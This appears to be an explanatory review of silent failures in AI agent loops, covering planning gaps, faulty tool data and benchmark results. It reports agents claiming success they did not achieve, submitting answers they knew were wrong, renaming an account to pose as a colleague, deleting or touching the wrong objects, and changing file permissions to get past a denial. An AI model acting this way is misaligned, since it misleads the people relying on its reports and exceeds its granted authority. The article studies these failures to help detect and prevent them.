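# Failure modes of agentic AI loops: how planning, tool use and self-fed outputs produce silent wrong results

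## How an agent loop works and what counts as a silent wrong result

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model, a program that generates text from the text it receives, picks an action, such as searching a database or editing a file. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result, and the model picks the next action. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, research questions and operate websites. When a run goes wrong, the agent may produce an error message or admit that it could not finish. In a silent failure, the agent instead ends with a confident message even though the result is wrong, unsafe or incomplete, and nobody learns of the problem until its consequences appear elsewhere.

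### One run, step by step

Suppose a hotel-booking company uses an agent for customer service. A customer writes, "Please cancel my Lisbon booking and refund me." The company requires the agent to check the customer's identity first, to refund only what the customer paid, and to pass any refund above €200 to an employee. The agent has four tools, which check identities, find bookings, cancel bookings and pay refunds.

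The software around the model, known as the harness, builds a prompt from the company's rules, a description of each tool and the customer's message. The model writes a short plan (check identity, find the booking, cancel it, refund it, confirm) and then a tool call, which is a structured request naming a tool and the values to use. The harness runs the call and adds the result to the end of the prompt, and the model reads the longer prompt and writes the next call. In a good run, the model confirms the customer's identity, finds booking B-209 at €180, cancels it and refunds €180. It then writes "I have cancelled your Lisbon booking and refunded €180" without requesting another tool, so the harness stops the loop.

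*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Each new prompt normally contains the whole previous prompt unchanged, with new items at the end, so a line added at step two is still present at step twenty. The closing message, however it is worded, marks only the point where the model stopped calling tools. The stopping rule does not check the message against the bookings database.

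Every model has a context window, which limits how long the prompt can grow. The window is the maximum number of tokens (word fragments) the model can handle in one call, counting both the prompt and the reply. When a long run approaches the limit, the harness can replace the older history with a shorter version, which engineers call compaction.

In testing, the trajectory is the full record of one run, with its messages, tool calls, tool results and final answer. The end state is what the files, databases or accounts contain after the run. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide to building such tests, gives the example of a flight-booking agent that may close with "Your flight has been booked" but succeeds only if the reservation exists in the database. The guide's sample test for a refund agent accordingly looks for a support ticket with the status "resolved" and a refund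 with the status "processed". It also searches the trajectory for an identity check and a refund of no more than $100, because a processed refund in the database does not show whether anyone verified the customer.

Writers define "agent" differently. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) uses "agent" only for the model and its prompting, and treats the harness as separate, whereas Anthropic points out that a test of an agent always tests the model and harness together. The wider sense, which includes the harness, is more useful for studying failures because the customer deals with both at once and either can be at fault.

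### Where a wrong value gets in

Suppose the same customer also has an earlier stay in Porto, booking B-187, at €150. The run can go wrong at three points.

An error can start in the plan. If the model assumes while planning that the customer has only one upcoming booking, its search will leave out the city and the agent will use whatever the search returns. No tool has returned anything at the planning stage, so the mistake comes entirely from the model.

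A tool can also return something false. For example, a model might request bookings whose "town" is Lisbon when the tool's name for that field is "city". A strict tool would reject the request, but a lenient one ignores the unknown word and returns the customer's next stay, which is in Porto. The reply lists a reference, a date and a price but no place name. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) gives a similar example from research, in which an agent queries a catalogue for the number of samples that meet two conditions. The catalogue's documentation gives one filter a slightly wrong name, so the catalogue ignores that filter and counts every sample that meets the other condition. The reply is well formed and carries status 200, the web's code for success. The mistake can't be detected from that reply alone,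 only through further queries to the same service, such as one that changes the filter to see whether the count changes.

The model's input also includes text it wrote earlier in the run, often notes on its progress between steps. The model may write "identity verified, Lisbon booking is B-187" after a search that verified nothing, and every later step receives that note as part of its input. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a summary that turns "not checked" into "verified" as a silent change of meaning, and recommends that stored evidence keep its source and uncertainty.

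Nothing in the context marks a wrong value as wrong. Each item in a Codex prompt has a type, which separates a message from a tool's output, and messages also have a role, which indicates how much weight their content should have. The model can therefore tell a customer's sentence from a database reply, but no label shows whether either is true. The €150 from the Porto booking arrives in the same format as the €180 would have. Conventional software has checks that confirm a stored item is intact, but Wang and colleagues observe that such checks are not enough for an agent's memory. An undamaged note may be false if it came from an unreliable source or misstates what happened.

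*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a record and a world. The record is everything the agent has in front of it: the task, its past actions, the receipts tools returned and its reasoning in between. The world is the database rows and files those actions produced. The record describes the world, but nothing ensures that the description is correct.

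### Wrong, unsafe and incomplete

Judging a result bad requires knowing what a good one would be. Wang and colleagues write a task specification as *S* = (*G*, *I*, *A*, *B*), where *G* is the outcome the user wants, *I* is the set of conditions that must hold where they apply, *A* is the set of actions the agent is permitted to take, and *B* is the budget of time, money or steps. The task is complete if *G* holds in the final state. It is complete *and compliant* only if every action also belonged to *A* and the conditions in *I* held. For the hotel agent, *G* is a cancelled Lisbon booking and a refund of €180, and *A* excludes refunds above €200 and any refund before an identity check.

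A result is wrong when the run delivers something incorrect in place of what the user asked for. For example, the agent cancels the Porto stay and refunds €150. When the task is to answer a question, the answer itself is the result to judge, and there may be no database row to inspect.

A result is unsafe when the agent took an action it had no permission to take, or broke a condition that had to hold. For example, the agent cancels the right booking and refunds the right sum without checking who was asking. *G* holds, and the run would pass a test that checked only the booking and the refund. Wang and colleagues describe another case, from a simulated software company. An agent needed to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of a code repository. While using the company chat as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague,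 and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The rename was unsafe because the agent had no authority under the task to change the user directory. The run was also incomplete because the agent never cloned the repository.

A result is incomplete when part of *G* is missing, as when the agent cancels the Lisbon booking but never pays the refund. Truncated data can cause the same failure less visibly. Suppose a customer asks the agent to cancel all 26 of a firm's bookings, and the search tool returns only the first 20 with no indication that there are more. The agent correctly cancels those 20 but misses the other six. Dip and colleagues class this kind of truncated results page as a silent fault of public web services.

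Stopping early can be the right result. If the Lisbon booking had cost €300, the agent should have handed the refund to an employee. The specification in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* allows this and calls it safe termination.

### Silent and honest failure

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) contrasts a loud, honest failure, such as a reply that the data is unavailable, with a silent fabrication, in which the agent asserts a specific result it never obtained. People and programs that use the agent's output can recover from an honest failure by looking the figure up elsewhere or trying again later. After a fabrication, they have no reason to do either because they don't know the agent failed.

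A small table can show the possibilities for a task with a checkable end state. In each row, the refund is the only part of the task in doubt.

| Refund in the payment records? | Agent's closing message | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | "I have refunded €180." | Success |
| No | "I could not issue the refund." | Honest failure |
| No | "I have refunded €180." | False success |
| Yes | "I could not issue the refund." | False alarm |

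*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) defines false success as a mismatch between the agent's claim of completion and the state of the environment. This is the clearest form of silent failure, though not the only one. The agent that skipped the identity check and then wrote "I have refunded €180" made a true statement that matched the payment records. The failure was still silent because the message didn't mention the skipped check, which an employee would have wanted to know about.

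*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of one agent system in daily use, looks for failures whose error signal never reaches a human in a form they can act on. By that standard, a failure is silent even if the system logged a warning, as long as nobody opens the log.

"Loud" can also describe what a tool returns. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, calls a tool failure loud when the agent receives an explicit error, and quiet when the call succeeds but returns a plausible wrong value. A run can still fail silently after a loud tool failure. If the refund tool returns "payment service unavailable" but the model still writes that it has refunded the customer, the customer doesn't see the error that the agent received.

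Older engineering texts use the phrase "silent failure" differently again. In the standard vocabulary of dependable computing, it means that a system delivers nothing at all, like a server that stops sending messages. A bad result without a warning is an "unsignaled" failure. The names for agent failures are also unsettled. *Failure Modes in Agentic AI*, a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, lists operational definitions with explicit boundaries among its goals for the field.

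### Fault, error and failure

That vocabulary distinguishes failures, errors and faults, which makes agent failures easier to analyze. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the known or supposed cause of an error.

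In the Porto case, the fault is that the search tool ignores words it does not recognise. This fault may have been dormant for years until a request with the word "town" activated it. The resulting error is that the context now contains B-187 as the reference of the Lisbon booking. The error is latent because no message flags it. The failure comes when the agent cancels the Porto stay and tells the customer that the Lisbon booking is taken care of.

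The chain can start over at each boundary between systems. The false reply is a failure of the tool, which did not answer the request. For the agent, the same reply is an external fault, and *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) treats the failures of tool servers this way. The agent's failure is in turn a fault for the hotel in Porto, which releases a room that its guest still wants. Avižienis and colleagues add that an external fault does harm only if the receiving system has a weakness that lets it in. Here the weakness is that neither the model nor the harness compared the booking's city with the customer's request before cancelling.

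Choosing which part to identify as the fault is therefore partly a judgement. It could be the lenient tool, the model that wrote "town", or the harness that let the cancellation through, and each choice points to a different repair. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes that standards also disagree about the terms "fault" and "error". It follows ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, in which a fault is the manifestation of an error, the reverse of the order above.

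Errors do not always become failures. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was searching for a flight and clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It typed the airport code "SEA" there, recognised the problem one step later, and eventually reopened the airline's site to resume the search. The hotel agent could recover just as easily if it opened the details of B-187 and saw "Porto" there before sending the cancellation.

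### Why a wrong step differs from a wrong answer

A chatbot that gives the wrong refund policy can do real damage, but only after a person reads the answer and acts on it, and that person may notice the error. An agent's mistakes, in Kraishan's phrase, "no longer stay on the page", because the agent itself books, transfers, writes and deletes.

Correcting the agent's text does not undo such a step. If an engineer restores the agent's memory to the moment before it cancelled the Porto stay, the stay remains cancelled. Deleting the mistake from the agent's history also leaves the database unchanged, and it removes the evidence that the database needs repair. In the simulated company, the renamed account would have kept its false name after any reset of the agent's state.

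Repeating a step carries its own risk. Conventional payment software guards against double payments by giving each request a key, so that the payment service can recognise and ignore a repeat. An agent's model writes each request afresh. Wang and colleagues note that a repeated request may therefore differ in content and form from the original, and a key derived from the original may not match it. If the confirmation of the €180 refund gets lost and the agent tries again, the customer could receive €360.

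The other difference is that an agent may run for dozens of steps with no reader except the model. A chatbot's false sentence also stays in the conversation and can mislead its later replies, but a human usually reads each reply before the next one. In the agent's run, the reference B-187 passes from the search result to the cancellation, then to the refund, and then to the closing message. Each of those steps handles its input correctly. By the end, the trajectory contains a search result, a cancellation receipt and a refund receipt that all agree because they come from the same wrong line.

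## Plans built on missing information or ended too early

A model's plan may rely on a guess about something the request leaves open, or it may omit a step, so that the model stops with part of the work undone. Either mistake can occur without an error message.

### A test of whether agents ask

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues at Scale AI (2026), measures how well agents recognise that they need to ask for help. The team started from 300 tasks that strong models could already do. Half require a change to a real software project, and half require a database query that answers a plain-English question. Annotators then removed or obscured facts needed for a correct result, leaving three to five gaps in each task. Of the 1,131 gaps, 42% are missing values, 36% are requests with several reasonable readings, and 22% are pairs of contradictory statements.

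Each gap had to be plausible in real work and have a single exact answer that appeared nowhere in the files. Annotators could not remove a value that an experienced developer would guess, such as a limit of three retries. The team also ran every task with and without the answers. It kept a task only if the reference models passed at most 5% of the time without them and at least one model passed close to 90% of the time with them.

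During the test, an agent can call a tool named ask_human, which uses a second language model to answer questions. This model compares the question with the task's list of gaps and returns the missing fact if the question targets one of them. It answers any other question, including one that is too broad, with "irrelevant question".

Ask-F1 measures how well an agent asks questions. It equals 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), where precision *P* is the share of the agent's questions that target a real gap, and recall *R* is the share of the gaps that those questions resolve. The score is low whenever either fraction is low. An agent that resolves four out of five gaps by asking 50 questions, only four of which are relevant, scores 14.5%.

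Trinh and colleagues tested four models that were current in April 2026. They counted a task as passed if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Database: all facts given | Database: agent may ask | Database: gaps resolved | Software: all facts given | Software: agent may ask | Software: gaps resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |
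| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |

The drop is steep partly because a task fails if even one gap is left unresolved. If the chances are independent, an agent that resolves each gap 60% of the time will resolve all four gaps in a task about 13% of the time, and will do so in at least one of three attempts about 34% of the time. That is close to what Gemini and Claude achieved on the database tasks. The pass rates therefore mostly reflect how many gaps the agents resolved, and recall is a better measure of how often an agent guesses.

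Newer models do much better. In early December 2026, Scale Labs' public ranking, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.67, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.33 and GPT-6 Astra at 65.32, against 9.67 for GPT-5.4. The ranking does not label its score, and some older models score higher there than in the paper (Claude Opus 4.6 has 38.33, up from 24), so a change in the testing may explain part of the gain. Leading models still do worse on these tasks than on tasks with complete specifications. Scale Labs lists several at about 99% on a newer version of the software benchmark that supplied half of HiL-Bench's tasks.

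### A query that answers a different question

One HiL-Bench task requires a count of "quick pit stops" but defines no time limit. The numbers in the following run are invented. The agent finds a database table that lists pit stop durations in milliseconds, but no definition of "quick". It settles on 25 seconds and writes a query that counts the rows below 25,000. The query returns 2,310, and the agent reports that as the number of quick pit stops. The person who asked meant stops under 22 seconds, of which there were 640.

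The database checked that the table and column existed and that the query was well formed, and it counted correctly. The figure of 2,310 is correct for the query the agent wrote, but that query did not use the intended limit. A colleague could find the mistake only by reading the query and knowing that limit. If the agent had requested the duration that counts as quick, the tool would have returned it.

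Recorded runs contain similar substitutions. GPT-5.4, asked to find mentorship badges, dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. In another run, the model mapped the phrase "stable economic conditions" to a column named economic_resilience, which, according to the notes supplied with the database, did not exist in the production system. This is worse than the pit-stop case because the agent had the information it needed to avoid the mistake.

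### Submitting an answer already recognised as wrong

Some agents notice the problem and submit anyway. Trinh and colleagues used a language model to sort more than 3,600 failed runs by type. They classed runs as alignment failures if the agent pursued the wrong goal or invented information to finish. In 45% of Claude Opus 4.6's alignment failures, the agent had explicit evidence that its output was wrong but still submitted it. Typically, Claude reasons that the task is impossible and then submits an empty result. For a database question, submitting an empty result amounts to claiming that no rows match.

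The 45% figure represents nine of 20 database runs in which the agent had no tool for asking. *HiL-Bench*, a shorter account by the same team (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), repeats the percentage without the count. When the agent could ask, the figure was eight runs out of 20, so the option made little difference in this small sample. GPT-5.3-Codex showed the same behaviour in 12 of 34 such runs with the tool available. The agent's doubt appears in these trajectories, but a person who receives only the submitted query never sees it.

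Trinh and colleagues also showed that training can improve how a model asks questions. They rewarded Qwen3 32B, a smaller open model, for each question that identified missing information and penalized it slightly for each irrelevant or repeated one. According to Elfeki and colleagues, its Ask-F1 rose by 28 points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks. A model trained only on database tasks also improved on software tasks, which the team takes as evidence of a general skill. That is plausible, but both kinds of task share the same asking tool and style of gap, and each evaluation used only 30 tasks.

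### Steps that the plan leaves out

HiL-Bench scores finished work, so it cannot separate a bad plan from bad execution. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests planning by itself, with 4,209 cases and 12 models. In the whole-plan protocol, the model gets a request and a set of tools and must write the complete plan and every tool call at once. In the step-by-step protocol, it gets a partly finished run, including what the tools returned, and chooses the next one to three actions. A language model then grades the answer against a reference run and marks any errors in six categories. One answer can contain several errors.

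| Error category | Whole plan, lowest to highest model | Step by step, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood goal | 0.3–7.8% | 3.0–9.0% |
| Incomplete plan (whole plan) or premature conclusion (step by step) | 2.9–47.9% | 0.8–4.4% |
| Violated constraint | 16.4–50.0% | 3.9–20.3% |
| Faulty logic, such as a missing prerequisite | 6.3–45.1% | 12.7–44.3% |
| Misused tool | 2.3–25.6% | 7.0–27.0% |
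| Invented facts or results | 2.7–32.8% | 0.0–2.6% |

GPT-5 had the lowest rate in both columns for incomplete plans and premature conclusions. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are out of date, but the difference between the protocols is still informative. Omitting part of a task when planning it all in advance is far more common than stopping too soon when choosing the next step with the latest tool result available. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since a full plan has many steps that could be left out, while the other rate covers a single decision. Small rates also add up over a run. If every decision carried an independent 2% risk of stopping too soon, about a third of 20-step runs would end early.

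Ordinary software catches failures with error handlers, code that runs when an operation reports a problem. An omitted step never starts, so it raises no error. If the hotel agent forgets the refund, its log shows an identity check, a search and a cancellation, all successful. The harness ends the run as it would a finished one, because the model has stopped requesting tools. If the agent's plan never included the refund, checking the run against that plan won't reveal the omission, because every planned item is done. Someone has to compare the end state with a list of required outcomes that comes from outside the run.

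A guess leaves more evidence than an omission. A reviewer reading the trajectory can see the query with the 25-second limit, but will find no line about the missing refund.

Sun and colleagues also gave the models impossible tasks, where the correct response was to refuse. The models refused in 60% to 80% of cases when the instructions contradicted each other, and in 6% to 65% when information was missing. To spot missing information, a model has to work out what the task requires, while a contradiction is visible in the text.

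### Acting before looking at the data

Agents could find much of the information they seem to lack by themselves. For *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, Roig (2025) read 900 trajectories from KAMI, a benchmark in which agents handle files, spreadsheets and databases. The three models, Granite 4 Small, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1, are now outdated, and their scores are a poor guide to how current agents perform. The trajectories remain useful because Roig traced how each run went wrong.

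Granite usually began its database tasks by querying tables whose names it had guessed. A wrong table name causes an error, and in many runs Granite then looked up the real names and succeeded. Guessing a value inside a query was more dangerous, because a filter that matches nothing doesn't cause an error. Granite filtered for the region "SW" without checking how regions were recorded in the database. The query returned zero, and Granite recorded zero as the answer.

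Successful runs usually checked which codes the data contained before filtering by them. DeepSeek passed all 30 trials of one database task, and in 27 of them it listed the existing region codes first. It also tended to investigate when a query returned a suspicious zero. But it was less consistent on a harder task with six questions, where it passed only 14 of 30 trials. Some runs failed because it had checked the status codes but not the location codes.

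In other failed runs, DeepSeek found that the company named in the request was not in the database and used a similarly named company instead. It often acknowledged the switch in its reasoning, but the file of numbers it delivered contained no note of it.

Short instructions helped a great deal. Adding an instruction to examine the database's structure first raised Granite's score on one task from 13 of 30 to 30 of 30. For DeepSeek, the same instruction, together with a rule that a missing company means an answer of zero, raised the average on the six-question task from 53% to 87.5%. A developer can require any agent to examine the structure first, but the rule about missing companies fills a gap in the request, and only someone who knows what the numbers are for can supply it.

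### Whether the user is to blame

One could object that the user caused the failures in these tests by leaving something out. No employee could know what "quick" means to a particular manager either. The objection is partly fair, because the HiL-Bench annotators deliberately made the answers impossible to find.

Still, a gap often becomes visible only once the work is under way. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks with the asking tool but without access to the database, the share of gaps it resolved fell from 61% to 11%. This result may not carry over to users, since a manager may know what "quick" means without having seen the table. But another of the benchmark's gaps involves seven columns that might each be the "overall" rating, and a user who has not looked at the data is unlikely to know they exist. An agent that has looked is in a better position to ask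 which one is meant.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, wrote 48 tasks, each in seven versions, one complete and six with the goal, context or constraints vague or missing. They ran five models in four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. With the goal missing, agents completed only 13.8% of runs. With the constraints missing, they completed 77.5%, slightly more than with full information, but none of those completed runs met the constraints. An agent can hardly obey a constraint it has never seen, so this result is a harsh measure of the agents, but it is still an accurate warning, because the work looks finished and nothing prompts anyone to check it. When the constraints were present but vague, agents completed the task within them in 33.7% of runs, compared with 76.5% with full information.

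Asking questions would not have made many of these runs succeed. Huang and colleagues estimated that if every agent that asked a question got full information, the success rate would rise from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when constraints were missing. Agents seldom ask about a rule when nothing suggests that one exists. The practical approach is for users to state what is off limits before the work begins, and for agents to raise the questions they run into.

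Even when the user is at fault for leaving out information, the agent is responsible for hiding the gap. Instead of asking the user or silently guessing, an agent can state its assumption and proceed. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) counts this as a separate response. A statement such as "I counted stops under 25 seconds" takes a moment to read and lets any reader correct an error that would otherwise be silent.

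That works for a count, which the agent can redo, but not for a deletion. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave coding agents incomplete instructions for maintenance work such as deleting old branches of a project or rolling back a release. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which the agent acted, depending on the model and harness, it touched the wrong object or did more than the task required. Agents were almost as likely to act when the instructions said the system was shared or live. The researchers switched off the confirmation prompts that these products can show, so the rates describe agents running without supervision.

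### The cost of asking too often

Confirmation prompts are likely to protect users less once approving them becomes a habit. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may well have been harmless, but a person who has approved a long series of them is likely to read the next one less carefully.

Asking more questions does not reliably bring more information. On the HiL-Bench database tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per task and Claude Opus 4.6 asked 4.5, yet both resolved about 60% of the gaps. *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports something similar for software tasks, where a model trained to ask only relevant questions that users can answer matched GPT-5's results with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. How often an agent asks also does not show whether it asks at the right moments.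 *CLEAT* (2026), which trains agents to judge when a question is worthwhile, found that methods with similar rates of asking differed substantially in how well they told vague requests from clear ones.

How much an agent should ask depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do. An unnecessary question about pit stops wastes a minute, but deleting the wrong database may be impossible to undo, so an agent should ask which one to delete even when it is fairly sure.

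### Checking the plan before acting

A developer can also add a review between planning and execution. In *PreFlect* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes a plan, compares it with a list of common planning errors, and revises it before acting. To build the list, the researchers took earlier tasks that the agent had sometimes solved and sometimes failed, and asked a model what separated the successful runs from the failed ones. The final list has three types of error: failing to check an answer against every condition in the request, choosing an unsuitable tool, and reading sources too superficially. If the run later stalls, the agent writes a new plan and reviews that one too.

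The test was GAIA, a set of questions that require searching the web, reading documents and reasoning in several steps. With GPT-4.1 the share of correct answers rose from 46.1% to 58.2%, and with Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 59.4%. The GPT-4.1 runs cost about 18% more. Without the list of errors, GPT-4.1 reached 50.3%, so a general instruction to criticise the plan accounts for about a third of the gain. Without the option to replan, it reached 51.5%.

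The reviewer flagged errors in 74% of the plans, and about two thirds of the flagged errors were conditions the plan didn't check. Some of these reports were probably false alarms, since the same agent solved 46% of the tasks without any review.

Sun and colleagues found smaller gains when they had a stronger model criticise a plan once before execution. On τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents, the share of GPT-4o's plans that the grader judged correct rose from 35% to 65.5%, but the average reward for the executed task rose only from 0.56 to 0.63. A better plan is therefore weak evidence that the agent will do the task better. Reviewing every step could also make results worse. Qwen3-VL-235B's accuracy fell from 78% to 67% when it criticised its own next actions without a list of error types.

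A reviewer can notice that a plan omits a refund the customer mentioned, but can't supply the time limit for a quick pit stop, because the reviewer has the same request and database as the planner. For the missing time limit, the reviewer can only add a step in which the agent asks for it.

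## What agents do when a tool returns partial or corrupted data

An agent with a sound plan can still go wrong if a tool gives it bad data. Researchers study this with fault injection, in which they deliberately break a tool at a known point in a run and record what the agent does next. Because they chose the fault, they know what the tool should have returned.

### A testbed with nine kinds of fault

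For *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Gün Kaynar, Boshen Yan and Carl Kingsford of Carnegie Mellon University built RetryRealistic, a sandbox with real files, real databases and a small local web server. Its eight tools let agents read, write, list and search for files, run a limited set of shell commands, query a database, request a web address and do arithmetic. Each of the 30 tasks has a known correct answer and a minimum number of tool calls, which ranges from two to seven. Each task also has a second route to the answer in case a fault blocks the first.

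The fault occurs on the first call that matches a preset target, such as an attempt to read a certain file. Three of the nine faults are temporary. A timeout, a network error and a locked database each have a 50% chance of clearing when the agent tries again. The other six are permanent: a denied permission, a required login, a missing item, a program that exits with an error, malformed output and a partial result. Repeating the call never fixes these, so the agent has to find the other route or report that the data is unavailable.

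The team tested each of four models three times on every task with every fault that could apply to it, for a total of 2,100 faulted runs. Claude Opus 5.5, which was not one of the agents, compared each final answer with the correct one. It marked an answer as fabricated if the agent asserted a wrong or unsupported value, and as an honest failure if the agent reported the problem or stated no result. The honest label is a little generous because it includes runs that ended with no answer.

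### Half the rows, reported as the total

In one run, the agent had to add up the revenue in a set of records. The correct total was $48,750, but the injected fault cut the data in half. The run then went wrong in four steps:

1. The agent called a tool to read the records.
2. The tool returned half of the rows. The rows were genuine and came without an error message.
3. The agent treated them as the complete set and added them up, correctly, to $32,000.
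4. The agent reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00".

The sum is right for the rows the agent had, but "across all rows" is false, because the agent never established how many rows there were. A reader who later learned that half the rows were missing couldn't correct the total. The rows that came through held about two thirds of the revenue, so doubling the reported total would give $64,000, which is too high.

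Kaynar and colleagues call the third step silent ingestion. The agent accepts faulty data as valid, without retrying or flagging a problem, and bases its answer on it. "Fabricated" is a slightly misleading label for the result, since the agent calculated accurately from real but incomplete data and then claimed more than the data supported.

### Outcomes by model and by fault

The four models differed widely in how often they recovered, and also in what they did when they failed.

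| Model | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| All four | 17.3% | 37.1% | 45.6% |

DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 have similar success rates, but Claude Haiku fabricated in about half of its unsuccessful runs and DeepSeek in about a sixth. A developer who compared only their success rates would miss this difference.

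The kind of fault mattered as well.

| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial result | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 27.8% | 58.3% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Program exits with an error | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
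| Item not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

Partial results led to far more fabrication than any other fault, with agents fabricating in 38.3% of the 324 runs assigned to it. The rate among agents that actually received incomplete data is probably higher. In 17 of the runs the agent never made the targeted call, and in 84 the fault changed nothing, for example because the tool had only one row to return. If every fabrication came from the remaining 223 runs, the rate would be about 56%.

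When agents were denied permission to a file, they mostly admitted failure and gave almost no correct answers. Their success rate was low partly because the testbed stopped them from changing file permissions. Without that restriction, DeepSeek's success rate on these tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. Outside a sandbox, an agent that changes a file's permissions to get access may be breaking the rule the denial was meant to enforce.

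Kaynar and colleagues conclude that how an agent fails depends more on the fault than on the model. In their analysis, the type of fault accounts for 6.1% of the variation in fabrication and the model for 3.8%. Most of the variation therefore has other sources, such as the particular task or chance, and a different set of four models could reverse the ranking. The finding that partial data is the most dangerous fault is better supported, because it held for all four models.

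### Whether fabrication follows a struggle

Agents might fabricate because they run short of steps after repeatedly trying a broken tool. To test this, the team counted how often agents repeated a call that had visibly failed, looking only at permanent faults.

| Retries of the failing call | Runs | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1,322 | 20.7% | 34.3% | 45.1% |
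| 2 | 84 | 11.9% | 69.0% | 19.0% |
| 3 or more | 129 | 7.0% | 82.2% | 10.9% |

More than nine in ten of the fabrications came from runs with at most one retry, so repeated retrying can't be the usual cause. Truncated results raise the fabrication rate in the top row, because they never visibly fail and every run with that fault and no other failing call is counted there. Among runs with a denied permission or a required login, fabrication stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried, so we can't conclude that retrying makes agents honest.

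For partial and malformed results, Kaynar and colleagues counted how often agents repeated the damaged call. Agents repeated it at most once in 554 of 609 runs, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication. They take the lack of repeats as a sign that the agent accepted the data. That reading is too strong for some runs, because an agent that suspected the data was damaged could go straight to another tool, which is better than repeating a call that will return damaged data again.

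### Changing only what the tool returns

A further experiment, on 27 of the tasks and all four models, gives better evidence for silent ingestion. The team kept the task, the targeted call and the persistence of the fault the same, and varied only whether the tool returned misleading partial data, a valid but empty result, or a plain statement that the data was unavailable.

| What the tool returned | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
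|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 35.2% | 22.8% | 42.0% |
| Valid but empty result | 19.8% | 24.7% | 55.6% |
| Data unavailable | 16.0% | 23.5% | 60.5% |

When the tool refused the request instead of returning partial data, agents fabricated less and reached the correct answer more often, presumably because they then looked for the other route. The rate of honest failure hardly changed. Partial data was therefore worse for the user than no data. The difference in fabrication was large for DeepSeek (25% of runs with partial data, none with a refusal) and small for Llama 3.1 8B (37% against 33%). A tool that can't return everything the agent asked for should report an error.

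### Faults that agents notice

The Carnegie Mellon grades cover final answers, so they don't show whether an agent that gave a wrong answer had noticed anything odd. Kraishan measured separately whether agents noticed faults, in 1,920 trials with six models. The 24 tasks involve simulated systems such as a file store, a trading account and a travel-booking service. In each trial with a fault, the fault occurred in one tool call, and the tools worked normally afterwards.

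Three of the faults produced an explicit error: a timeout, a tool that had disappeared, and a parameter the tool no longer recognised. The fourth returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number off by 20% to 60% or a list missing one item. A judge model then used the call, the result and the agent's next message to classify whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The judge was not told which trials contained a fault.

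Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value, and 26.8% of trials in which the tool had worked correctly.

Agents objected in 58.8% of trials with a wrong value, but they also question about a quarter of the results that are fine, so they would have made some of those objections anyway. If the same background rate applies everywhere, about 27 of every 100 trials with a wrong value would have brought an objection whatever the tool returned. The wrong value prompted an objection in 32 of the other 73, or about 44%. The same calculation for explicit errors gives 88%. The 44% is a rough estimate, because the 58.8% has a wide margin of error (a 95% interval from 45.7% to 71.2%), but it suggests that wrong values alert agents less than half the time.

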